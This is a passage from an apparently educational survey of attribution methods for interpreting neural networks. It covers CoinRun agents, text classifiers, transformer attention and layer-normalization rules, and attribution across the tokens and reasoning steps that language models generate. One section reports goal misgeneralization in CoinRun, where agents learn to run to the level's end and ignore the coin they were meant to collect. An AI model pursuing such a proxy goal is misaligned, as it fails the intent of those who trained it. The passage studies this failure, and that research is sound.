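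### CoinRun: editing the agent and moving the coin

Another way to test an attribution is to change the agent instead of the game. Interpretability researchers did this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs through randomly generated levels, dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, so the critic in effect estimates the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

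"Understanding RL Vision" used integrated gradients, but computed them for the activations of a hidden convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The researchers set all of these activations to zero as the baseline, so they didn't have to choose an empty screen. They then grouped the layer's feature maps into a few components that tended to receive attribution together. They gave each component a name, such as "coin", "buzzsaw" or "enemy moving left", based on the image patches that activated it most.

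If the agent uses a component to detect buzzsaws, removing that component should make the agent run into buzzsaws without otherwise changing its behavior. To remove a component with direction $v$ among the feature maps, the researchers multiplied the next layer's weights by $P = I - vv^{\top}/\lVert v \rVert^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This deletes everything along $v$ and leaves the rest. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what defeated it.

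| Agent | Lost to a buzzsaw | Lost to an enemy moving left | Lost to an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| "Buzzsaw" removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| "Enemy moving left" removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

This is some of the best evidence for any attribution of an agent, because the prediction was specific, could easily have failed, and was tested against behaviour. The rise in losses to enemies moving right is not very surprising, since enemies can turn round. But the account of buzzsaws is incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible and left the agent unchanged, it lost to them in 32.20 percent of levels, so even without the component it must have had other ways to detect them.

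Two researchers judged an average of 20 percent of the components interpretable in agents trained on only 100 different levels, compared with 84 percent in agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels finished less than two thirds of unseen levels, while those trained on 100,000 finished over 99 percent. The judgements were subjective, but they suggest that attribution by objects works best on agents that have had to learn about objects in general.

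On ordinary levels, the coin component raised the critic's value, as one would expect if the agent had learned to pursue the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall, and tested them on levels where it lay elsewhere. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent from the attribution study does the same, unless it happens to run into the coin on the way.

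This can be hard to see from the rate at which an agent collects coins, because the coin is often in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on remedies, the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A developer who knows about the failure can easily reduce it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels helped a great deal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the failure, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

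Attribution would have had difficulty revealing the problem beforehand. Some of the CoinRun attribution scores had odd signs, and the explanation proposed for them shows why. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's value should rise by 2 percent when the end comes into view. The network can add 1 percent for the coin and 1 percent for the wall, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall, and its output on ordinary levels is the same. An accurate attribution reflects whichever split the network learned. A positive score for the coin could therefore come from an agent that treats the coin as a goal or from one that treats it as a sign that the level is nearly over.

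After the coin was moved, it generally stopped receiving positive attribution. In one run that researchers followed from start to finish, the critic's value rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than when the coin came into view. Gradient maps by Langosco and colleagues likewise gave strong attribution to the end wall and only occasional attribution to the coin. The evidence from the hidden layer is less certain, because the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the small squares that display the player's speed, and the researchers had regrouped the feature maps on those levels. The coin component may have kept some influence without appearing in the list. By the time they did this analysis, the researchers had already seen the agent run past the coin.

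These were also mostly maps of the critic, which doesn't choose the actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic assigned high value to the end of the level, while further experiments suggested that the actor had simply learned to move right.

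## Computing word scores for a text classifier

For a text classifier, such as a model that labels film reviews positive or negative, the obvious target to explain is the score of the class it chose. An agent has no such obvious target. With two classes, one can also explain the difference between their scores. The input is the difficult part, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

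The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a row in a table that usually holds several hundred numbers learned in training. The rest of the network computes with these continuous numbers, so the class score has a derivative with respect to the embedding. It has no derivative with respect to the word itself, because row numbers are arbitrary labels and no word lies halfway between two rows.

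### Turning an embedding's gradient into one score

Differentiating the class score with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of token $i$ gives a vector $g_i$ as long as the embedding, but a heatmap over a sentence needs one number per token. One common choice is the length, or norm, of the gradient. Another is gradient times input, summed over the dimensions of the embedding:

$$\lVert g_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}\,, \qquad g_i^{\top} e_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, e_{ij}$$

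The choice can reverse the ranking, as two tokens with two-dimensional embeddings show.

| | Gradient | Embedding | Norm | Product with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (3, −4) | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 |
| Token 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | +2 |

Token 1 matters more than three times as much as token 2 when scored by the norm, but token 2 matters more when scored by the product, which also shows token 1 counting against the class.

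The gradient's norm measures how fast the class score would change if the word's embedding moved in the most sensitive direction. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that raise the score from words that lower it. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. For token 1, the two dimensions contribute 3 and −4 to this product, which nearly cancel to give −1.

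Neither number corresponds to an edit that someone could make to the text. The effect of replacing the word with another whose embedding is $e'$ can be estimated as $g_i^{\top}(e' - e_i)$. For token 1, a word at (2, 1) would raise the score by an estimated 3, and a word at (1, 2) would lower it by 4. The product of −1 does not show how much the choice of word matters there. These estimates are linear, though, and the embeddings of real words may be too far apart for them to hold.

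With integrated gradients, a word's score is usually the sum of its attributions over the embedding dimensions. Summing preserves completeness, while taking a norm would lose both completeness and the signs.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Text has no baseline as natural as a black image is for image models. People have used three substitutes: a vector of zeros, the padding token that fills short texts up to a fixed length, and the mask token. The mask token hides words that models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, learn to guess during training.

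Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline. Training doesn't determine where the padding token's embedding lies, so it may be close to a word with a definite meaning. The same is true of a vector of zeros. The mask token has replaced many different words during training, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to every word. However, some models, such as GPT-2, don't have a mask token. A sentence made up entirely of mask tokens is also unlike the training texts, where most of the words around a mask were visible.

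The choice of baseline token has a large effect. Enguehard applied integrated gradients to BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, all trained to classify sentences from film reviews. One measure was comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted class's probability falls after removing the 20 percent of words with the highest scores. On DistilBERT, comprehensiveness rose from 0.251 with the padding token to 0.445 with the mask token.

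Enguehard's log-odds scores, which compare the logarithms of the probabilities, are less suitable for comparing baselines. Gradient times input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds score on BERT changed from −0.454 in the padding results to −0.263 in the mask results, probably because the test replaced words with whichever token served as the baseline for the attribution methods. Comprehensiveness for gradient times input stayed at 0.092, so it is the safer measure for this comparison.

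### Discretized integrated gradients

Whatever the baseline, a straight line from it to a word passes through points that match no word. The network never saw such embeddings in training, so the gradients there may reveal little about how it handles language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it stays closer to real words. It runs backwards from the word $w$ to the baseline $w'$ in $m$ steps:

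1. Look among the nearest neighbours of the current word for an anchor, a real word to pass close to. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step, and the "max-count" version picks the one with the most dimensions already in range.
2. Keep each dimension of the anchor that lies between the current word and the baseline. Replace every other dimension with $w_j - \frac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j)$, a small step from the current word towards the baseline. The result is the next point on the path.
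3. Continue from the anchor until the path has $m$ points.
4. Multiply the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point, dimension by dimension, and add up the products:

$$\text{DIG}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_j}\,\big(x_j^{k+1} - x_j^k\big)$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $x^k$ is the $k$th point, counted from the baseline. For example, with a word at (4, 2), a baseline at (0, 0), an anchor at (3, 5) and four steps, the anchor's first coordinate stays at 3 because it is between 0 and 4. Its second coordinate, 5, is not between 0 and 2, so it becomes 2 − 2/4 = 1.5, and the path goes through (3, 1.5).

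Sanyal and Ren tested the method on the same three models with three sets of film reviews, using the padding token as the baseline. The average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT on the sentence data, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to as much as 0.310. They report that their method beat all the others on every measure in eight of the nine combinations of model and data. Their tables show a few exceptions. For example, comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on one set of reviews was 0.149 with ordinary integrated gradients and 0.148 with the better discretized version.

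It's less clear that staying close to real words caused the improvement. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between closeness and the log-odds score averaged only 0.32. In one ablation, Sanyal and Ren picked the anchor at random from the whole vocabulary. On long reviews from the film site IMDB, that alone improved DistilBERT's log-odds score from −0.446 to −0.834 (lower is better). The best search for a nearby word reached −0.878, so random anchors gave most of the gain in this case.

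The new path also makes the integral harder to compute. With ordinary integrated gradients, more steps bring the scores closer to completeness, but they lengthen the new path, which increases the error. Three rounds of inserting midpoints between neighbouring points reduced the error from 4.9 to 1.9 percent, but the log-odds score got slightly worse.

### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard sees the problem in the sentence as a whole. Integrated gradients moves every word towards the baseline at once, so halfway along the path the model reads a sentence of half-words that may mean something quite different from the original. The sequential version moves one word and leaves the others alone. Its baseline for word $i$, written $\bar{x}^i$, is the original sentence with only that word masked:

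$$\text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

One repeats this for every word, adds up the values across each word's dimensions to get its score, and divides all the scores by a common factor. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) on the film review sentences. Enguehard used the greedy version of the discretized method.

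| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

The discretized method beats integrated gradients with the padding token, as Sanyal and Ren found, but does worse with the mask token, both on these sentences and in the rest of the nine combinations. Changing the baseline token therefore helped integrated gradients more than bending the path did. The sequential method has the best result in every column, and its results hardly depend on the token. With the mask token, however, ordinary integrated gradients beat it on IMDB reviews with RoBERTa, scoring 0.441 to its 0.404.

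The sequential method is much closer to occlusion than its formula suggests. Completeness holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the occlusion score, which is the output for the full sentence minus the output with word $i$ masked. Dividing all scores by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the method ranks words by how much the output falls when each is masked on its own, which can be computed without gradients. This may also explain the method's success, because comprehensiveness measures how the output changes when words are removed. On BERT, comprehensiveness rose from 0.373 with 10 steps to 0.392 with 50, as one would expect if the sum were approaching the occlusion score.

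For a 25-word sentence, the sequential method with 50 steps takes 1,250 gradient computations, while occlusion takes 26 runs of the model. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics card to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews. Like other methods that remove one part at a time, the sequential method can also give low scores to two words that are redundant with each other, such as "brilliant" and "wonderful" in one review.

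A tokenizer may split a word into pieces, each of which gets its own score. In one of Enguehard's examples, a review calls a film "junk food cinema at its greasiest". Integrated gradients highlighted "gr" in the last word, and the sequential method highlighted "ea". People read whole words, so it makes sense to add up the scores of the pieces to get one score for "greasiest".

### How attention and layer normalization distort the scores

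BERT and nearly all later language models are transformers. In each layer, attention heads let the vector of one token draw on the vectors of the others. For token $j$, a head computes a weight for every token $i$ and outputs the weighted average

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \exp(q_{i'j})}$$

where $q_{ij}$ measures how well the two tokens match. The weights are computed from the same input as the vectors, so the head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

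The simplest such product, $x \cdot x$, equals 9 at $x = 3$. Its gradient there is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show in *XAI for Transformers* that the total score assigned to an attention head's inputs likewise differs from the score assigned to its output. The discrepancy depends on how the match scores and the vectors vary together, so a map may overstate the contribution of some heads and understate that of others.

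Layer normalization has a worse effect. It subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Both (1, 3) and (2, 6) become (−1, 1), so changing a vector's length leaves the output practically unchanged. But gradient times input measures the effect of shrinking a vector to zero. Ali and colleagues derive that the total score shrinks to a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{Var}[x])$ of its value when it is passed back through the layer. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about a millionth remains. Individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores can cancel, but they no longer add up to the output. LRP relies on each layer preserving the total, so it needs different rules for these two operations.

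Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become linear, and the ordinary LRP rule applies. For an attention head it is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

In the $x \cdot x$ example, holding one factor at 3 gives a gradient of 3 and the correct score of 9. In code, one detaches the two quantities so that no gradient passes through them, then computes gradient times input as usual.

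The scores were tested with a form of the insertion test, which starts from a sentence of "unknown" tokens and restores the words from the highest score to the lowest. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as words are restored.

| Method | Film review sentences | IMDB reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
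| Attention weights, last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.663 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.659 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Repair for attention only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Repair for layer normalization only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both repairs | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from the repair for layer normalization. The repair for attention adds little on its own and slightly lowers the result on IMDB reviews.

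Ali and colleagues used their method to look for bias in a public DistilBERT classifier of film reviews. They explained the difference between the positive and negative scores and ranked people's names by their contributions to it. They preferred this to filling names into template sentences, which can be unlike the training data. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Names such as "lee" and "barry" had the most positive contributions, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names with the most negative. Swapping the names in the real reviews would have been a simple way to confirm the ranking.

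### AttnLRP and the dispute over fixed attention

Holding the attention weights constant leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. For example, if the word "not" affects a head only by changing which other word the head attends to, its score doesn't include that effect.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance back through the attention weights as well. Where two quantities multiply, each gets half, so the two factors of 3 × 3 = 9 get 4.5 each. The half that goes to the weights must then pass through the softmax. For softmax inputs $x_i$ with outputs $s_i$, the rule is

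$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

This rule doesn't preserve total relevance. For inputs (2, 0), the softmax is (0.88, 0.12). If the first output receives a relevance of 1, the first input gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second gets 0, and the remaining 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax returns equal shares even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output isn't due to the inputs. For layer normalization, they arrive at the same rule as Ali and colleagues.

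*AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* compared the methods on LLaMa 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, classifying IMDB reviews. Words were removed from least to most relevant and then in the reverse order, and each method was scored by the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area is better. AttnLRP scored 2.50, Ali and colleagues' rule 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23, gradient times input 0.12 and a random order −0.01. The gap between AttnLRP and Ali and colleagues' rule was larger for Mixtral, which sends each token through a few of its subnetworks and uses additional softmax layers to choose them. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, the token rated most relevant was part of the correct answer 96 percent of the time with AttnLRP and 50 percent with Ali and colleagues' rule. This test measures plausibility,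 because it assumes that the model uses only the answer.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of removing words one at a time, and finds that the two agree better when relevance bypasses the softmax, as it does under Ali and colleagues' older rule. AttnLRP ought to have an advantage in this comparison, because its scores include a word's effect on the attention weights, which the model recomputes after each removal.

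A weakness in the softmax rule may contribute. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so (102, 100) gives the same output as (2, 0). But the rule multiplies by the inputs themselves, so it assigns about +12.2 and −11.9 for (102, 100), compared with 0.24 and 0 for (2, 0). *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the rule is the same as gradient times input for that layer, so the weakness is the usual problem of an implicit baseline at zero.

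Splitting products equally also makes the result depend on how the code groups the factors. In $(a \cdot b) \cdot c$, the factors $a$, $b$ and $c$ get a quarter, a quarter and a half, while in $a \cdot (b \cdot c)$ they get a half, a quarter and a quarter. This is the old objection to LRP, that two networks with identical outputs can receive different attributions.

According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), DAVE, a recent method for image transformers, also holds the attention weights fixed. The cumulative curves and the removal of single words measure different things, and no comparison so far settles which of the two rules a user should prefer for a new model. It makes sense to compute scores with both rules and distrust words whose scores change sign between them.

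*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes the latest comparison of AttnLRP with gradient methods, but it scores parts of the model instead of words. For attention heads and feed-forward layers, integrated gradients scored slightly higher than AttnLRP on all ten tasks. Gradient times input did about as well as the other two on grammar tasks but failed on arithmetic, scoring 0.14 on addition against 1.20 for integrated gradients and 1.19 for AttnLRP.

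LRP has also been hard to implement in software, because it needs a rule for every operation in a network. Achtibat and colleagues' library, LXT, replaces the backward pass of each layer in the models it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP rules to the graph of operations that the differentiation library records during an ordinary run. This is meant to make the method independent of the model's architecture.

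### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Attention weights are a convenient candidate for word scores because the model already computes one for each token, and they sum to one. A well-known dispute arose in 2019 over whether these weights explain the model's predictions.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied mainly recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer. The attention weights agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out words. The researchers could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. When such weights exist, a heatmap of the original weights can't be the only account of why the model decided as it did.

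Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights together with everything else. When they trained entire models to make the same predictions with different attention, the alternative weights were less useful to a simpler network than the original ones. They also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what people expect of one, and that finding different weights that give the same prediction counts against attention only if an explanation has to be unique.

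In 2020, Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone would use attention to find which words drove a prediction. Saliency methods were designed for that purpose and take the whole network into account.

Later evidence supports Bastings and Filippova on scoring input words. Last-layer attention and attention rollout both did worse than plain gradient times input on all seven text datasets that Ali and colleagues used for the insertion test. Rollout multiplies the attention weights through all the layers to trace information back to the input. On LLaMa 2, it scored −0.64 on IMDB reviews, below a random order. Achtibat and colleagues even cite Wiegreffe and Pinter to support the view that attention alone is inadequate, so little of the original disagreement remains on this point. Attention weights can still show accurately where a head draws its information from.

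The results are poor because the weights are the same for the positive and negative classes, are never negative, and don't account for the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. According to *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam et al., 2025), including the vectors' lengths only partly helps, because it leaves out the rest of the transformer. Two later methods include more of the transformer. GlobEnc combines vector lengths with rollout, and DecompX also follows each token's contribution through the feed-forward layers.

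Raiyan and colleagues used such scores to shorten the texts they gave to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. When they kept the 60 percent of tokens that GlobEnc ranked highest, classification accuracy fell only from 94.9 to 94.2 percent, but success on mathematical reasoning fell from 78.6 to 24.3 percent. The scores came from a small BERT model, so the experiment tests their usefulness without testing whether they reflect which words Llama-3 relies on.

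Attention does better in combination with gradients. On LLaMa 2, a rollout weighted by gradients scored 1.61, ahead of integrated gradients. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method along these lines that resembles Grad-CAM. The positions of the tokens take the place of the image grid, and the vectors that an attention head averages take the place of the feature maps. For token $i$ in one layer, the score is

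$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's vector, $w_c$ is the gradient of the target with respect to that entry of the head's output, and $\lambda_i$ is a softened attention weight. On Llama and Mistral models, the method did well when the test removed the words it had marked as important. When the test kept only those words, no method was consistently best.

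## Attributing text that a language model generates

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. Each prediction is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so any attribution method for text classifiers can explain it. Explaining a sentiment classifier's output for a review takes one map, but explaining a 500-token reply this way takes 500, each covering the prompt and all earlier tokens in the reply.

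Stacking the maps gives a matrix with a row for each generated token and a column for each token that could have influenced one of them. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the first row has 1,000 scores and the last has 1,499, for a total of 624,750. That is too many to read as a heatmap, so the analyst has to choose which part of the reply to explain and how to combine the rows.

### One token, a pair of tokens or the whole reply

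The usual target for a single token is its log-probability. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, the gradient for the chosen token $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x} - \sum_v p_v\, \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients across the vocabulary. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raises all logits together, which a map of the logit alone would include. It also makes the gradient shrink when the model is confident in the token, as with an agent's action probabilities. This happens often in generated text, which contains many tokens that the model is almost certain of, such as "States" after "the United".

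Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why the model chose one token instead of a particular other one. For a chosen token $y$ and an alternative $f$, the target is

$$\log p_y - \log p_f = z_y - z_f$$

The softmax's denominator cancels when one token's log-probability is subtracted from another's, so the gradient of the difference doesn't shrink just because the model is confident. Subtracting two Q-values in the same way helps explain why an agent steered left instead of right.

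Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The table gives invented scores, from gradient times input, for the two nouns.

| Target | "keys" | "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit of "is" | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Difference | +1.5 | −0.8 |

A map of "are" alone suggests that both nouns support it, because either noun makes a verb likely at this point. The contrast with "is" shows that "keys" supports the plural and "cabinet" counts against it. Subtracting the map of "is" from the map of "are" gives this contrast, because gradient times input is linear in the target. The gradient's norm isn't linear, so there one has to differentiate the difference between the two targets.

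In experiments on GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, Yin and Neubig found that contrastive maps agreed better than ordinary ones with the words that should determine the choice grammatically. The contrastive maps also helped people predict which of two tokens the model would prefer. Agreement with grammar is a test of plausibility, since a model could choose the right verb for a bad reason. Someone must also supply the alternative token, and the map depends on which one they pick. For example, "are" and "were" differ in tense, so "keys" may be irrelevant to the choice between them.

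To explain a whole reply $r$ to a prompt $p$, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

One backward pass gives the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply. The resulting scores apply only to that exact wording, so a paraphrase counts as a different reply. A prompt sentence that makes one paragraph of the reply more likely and another less likely can score near zero, because the two effects cancel. The same choice of which output to attribute arises when a model answers questions about a video in words.

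### The cost of 500 tokens

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from only the tokens before it. One forward pass can therefore recompute every prediction in a finished 500-token reply. But a backward pass has to start from a single number, so attributing the reply token by token takes 500 backward passes, or 10,000 with 20-step integrated gradients.

The computation a perturbation method needs depends on the number of tokens it masks, not the number of log-probabilities it explains, because masking one token and rerunning the model shows the change in every later log-probability. Filling the matrix for the example above takes 1,499 of these runs, plus one for the original text. Occlusion can therefore need less computation than integrated gradients when the reply is long and the prompt is short.

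Huang and Chan timed several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that gave one-word verdicts on IMDB reviews. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds, integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds, and Value Zeroing, which sets each token's representation to zero in turn, took 45.2 seconds. If each token of a 500-token reply took as long as the one-word verdict, these methods would take about 5 minutes, 54 minutes and 6 hours, respectively. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, took 0.32 seconds and would take less than 3 minutes for the whole reply.

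### Grad-ELLM: Grad-CAM for a decoder

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM scores each token by weighting its value vector (the vector that attention averages) with a gradient and a softened attention weight. In a decoder, it takes the gradient of the next token's logit at the last position, where the model predicts that token. It adds up the scores from several layers and rescales them. For a longer reply, it repeats this for each generated token and combines the maps.

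Like Grad-CAM, the method stops at internal layers, weights their features by a gradient and drops negative scores. It doesn't need to average the gradient over positions, because attention delivers only one vector to the last position. If it used the model's actual attention weights, a token's score would be its value vector multiplied by that vector's gradient along this route, much as in HiResCAM.

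The softened weights come from rescaling the match scores to a range from 0 to 1 instead of applying the softmax. For match scores of 4, 3 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the rescaling gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Huang and Chan do this to bring out tokens that the model hardly attended to but that resemble the ones it did. However, the rescaled weights no longer describe what the model did in this run. In deletion and insertion tests, the softmax weights gave better results on average for Llama, while the two versions were about equal for Mistral.

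Grad-ELLM, like Grad-CAM, also assumes that a position deep in the network still represents the input at that position. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions at every layer. By a late layer, the vector at "it" may mostly contain information about the bottle that "it" refers to, but the map will still credit "it".

The number of layers also affects Grad-ELLM's results. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept the best number for each model and dataset, judged by the same measures they then used to compare the methods. This favours Grad-ELLM, because the rival methods mostly ran with default settings. Even with this advantage, its results on free text are mixed. In a test that removes highly scored words, it came second to Value Zeroing when two models continued Wikipedia biographies. When the models answered questions about short stories, it did worse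 than last-layer attention on both, and on one of them it scored 0.593, against 0.592 for random scores.

### Influence that runs through the reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a prompt says that Ann buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and that the pens are blue. The model first writes the step "She has 12 blue pens" and then the answer "12". The table gives each earlier sentence's share of influence on each generated sentence.

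| | Prompt: boxes of pens | Prompt: the pens are blue | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: "She has 12 blue pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer: "12" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Scoring the prompt directly against the answer gives both sentences 0.1, which wrongly suggests that the colour of the pens matters as much as their number. Both scores are low because the model can copy the 12 from its own reasoning, but the 12 appears there only because of the sentence about the boxes. The path from the boxes through the reasoning to the answer adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which raises the boxes' score from 0.1 to 0.82. The same path for the colour adds only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which raises its score to 0.18.

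Backpropagation alone can't trace this path because the model wrote "12" by picking one token from its vocabulary, and that choice has no derivative. An ordinary backward pass treats the written reasoning as a fixed input, just as a saliency map of a recurrent agent's current step treats the agent's memory as fixed.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that adds up all such paths. It starts from the matrix $T$ of raw scores, which can come from any attribution method. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total:

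$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Every generated token or sentence then has incoming weights that add up to 1, and these weights form a graph whose edges run forward through the text. The total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ the paths with one stop on the way, $A^3$ those with two, and so on. The sum ends by itself because no token can influence an earlier one. To explain part of the reply, one adds up its rows in $Y$ and reads off the prompt's columns.

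One can picture the calculation as a random walk that starts at the answer. At each step, the walk jumps to an earlier sentence, with probabilities given by the weights, and it stops when it reaches a sentence in the prompt. A prompt sentence's score is the probability that the walk ends there.

### How far to trust the graph

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and three perturbation methods. They compared it with what they call row attribution, which adds up the same method's direct prompt scores for the sentences being explained. In deletion tests on the prompt sentences, they tracked the probability of the original output and summarized each curve in two ways.

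| Data | Models | CAGE better | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions and lists of facts | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |
| Multi-step questions and lists of facts | Llama 3 3B, Qwen 3 4B | 40 of 40 | 11% | 28% |
| Mathematics | All four | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |

The 40 comparisons in each row aren't independent, since they reuse the same prompts and models, and some of the gains are tiny. For Qwen 3 8B on the lists of facts, one perturbation method's score improved only from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better). But all 120 comparisons went in the same direction, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

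The choice of attribution method can matter more than whether CAGE's graph is used. On the multi-step questions with the two 8B models, integrated gradients with CAGE did worse than every perturbation method without it. For Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients with CAGE scored 0.361 on one measure, where lower is better, while the best perturbation method without CAGE scored 0.249. Part of that gap may come from the test, which replaces sentences with the same end-of-text tokens that two of the perturbation methods use to compute their scores.

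The abstract's claim of average faithfulness gains of "up to 40%" comes from a different experiment. Walker and Ewetz used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences and counted how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because it assumes that the model uses all the relevant sentences about equally.

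Because CAGE normalizes each row to add up to 1, a step that barely depends on the prompt still passes back all its influence. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.67 and 0.33, just as 20 and 10 would. CAGE therefore can't show that a step came mainly from what the model learned in training. It also discards evidence against an output, such as an instruction that made the output less likely.

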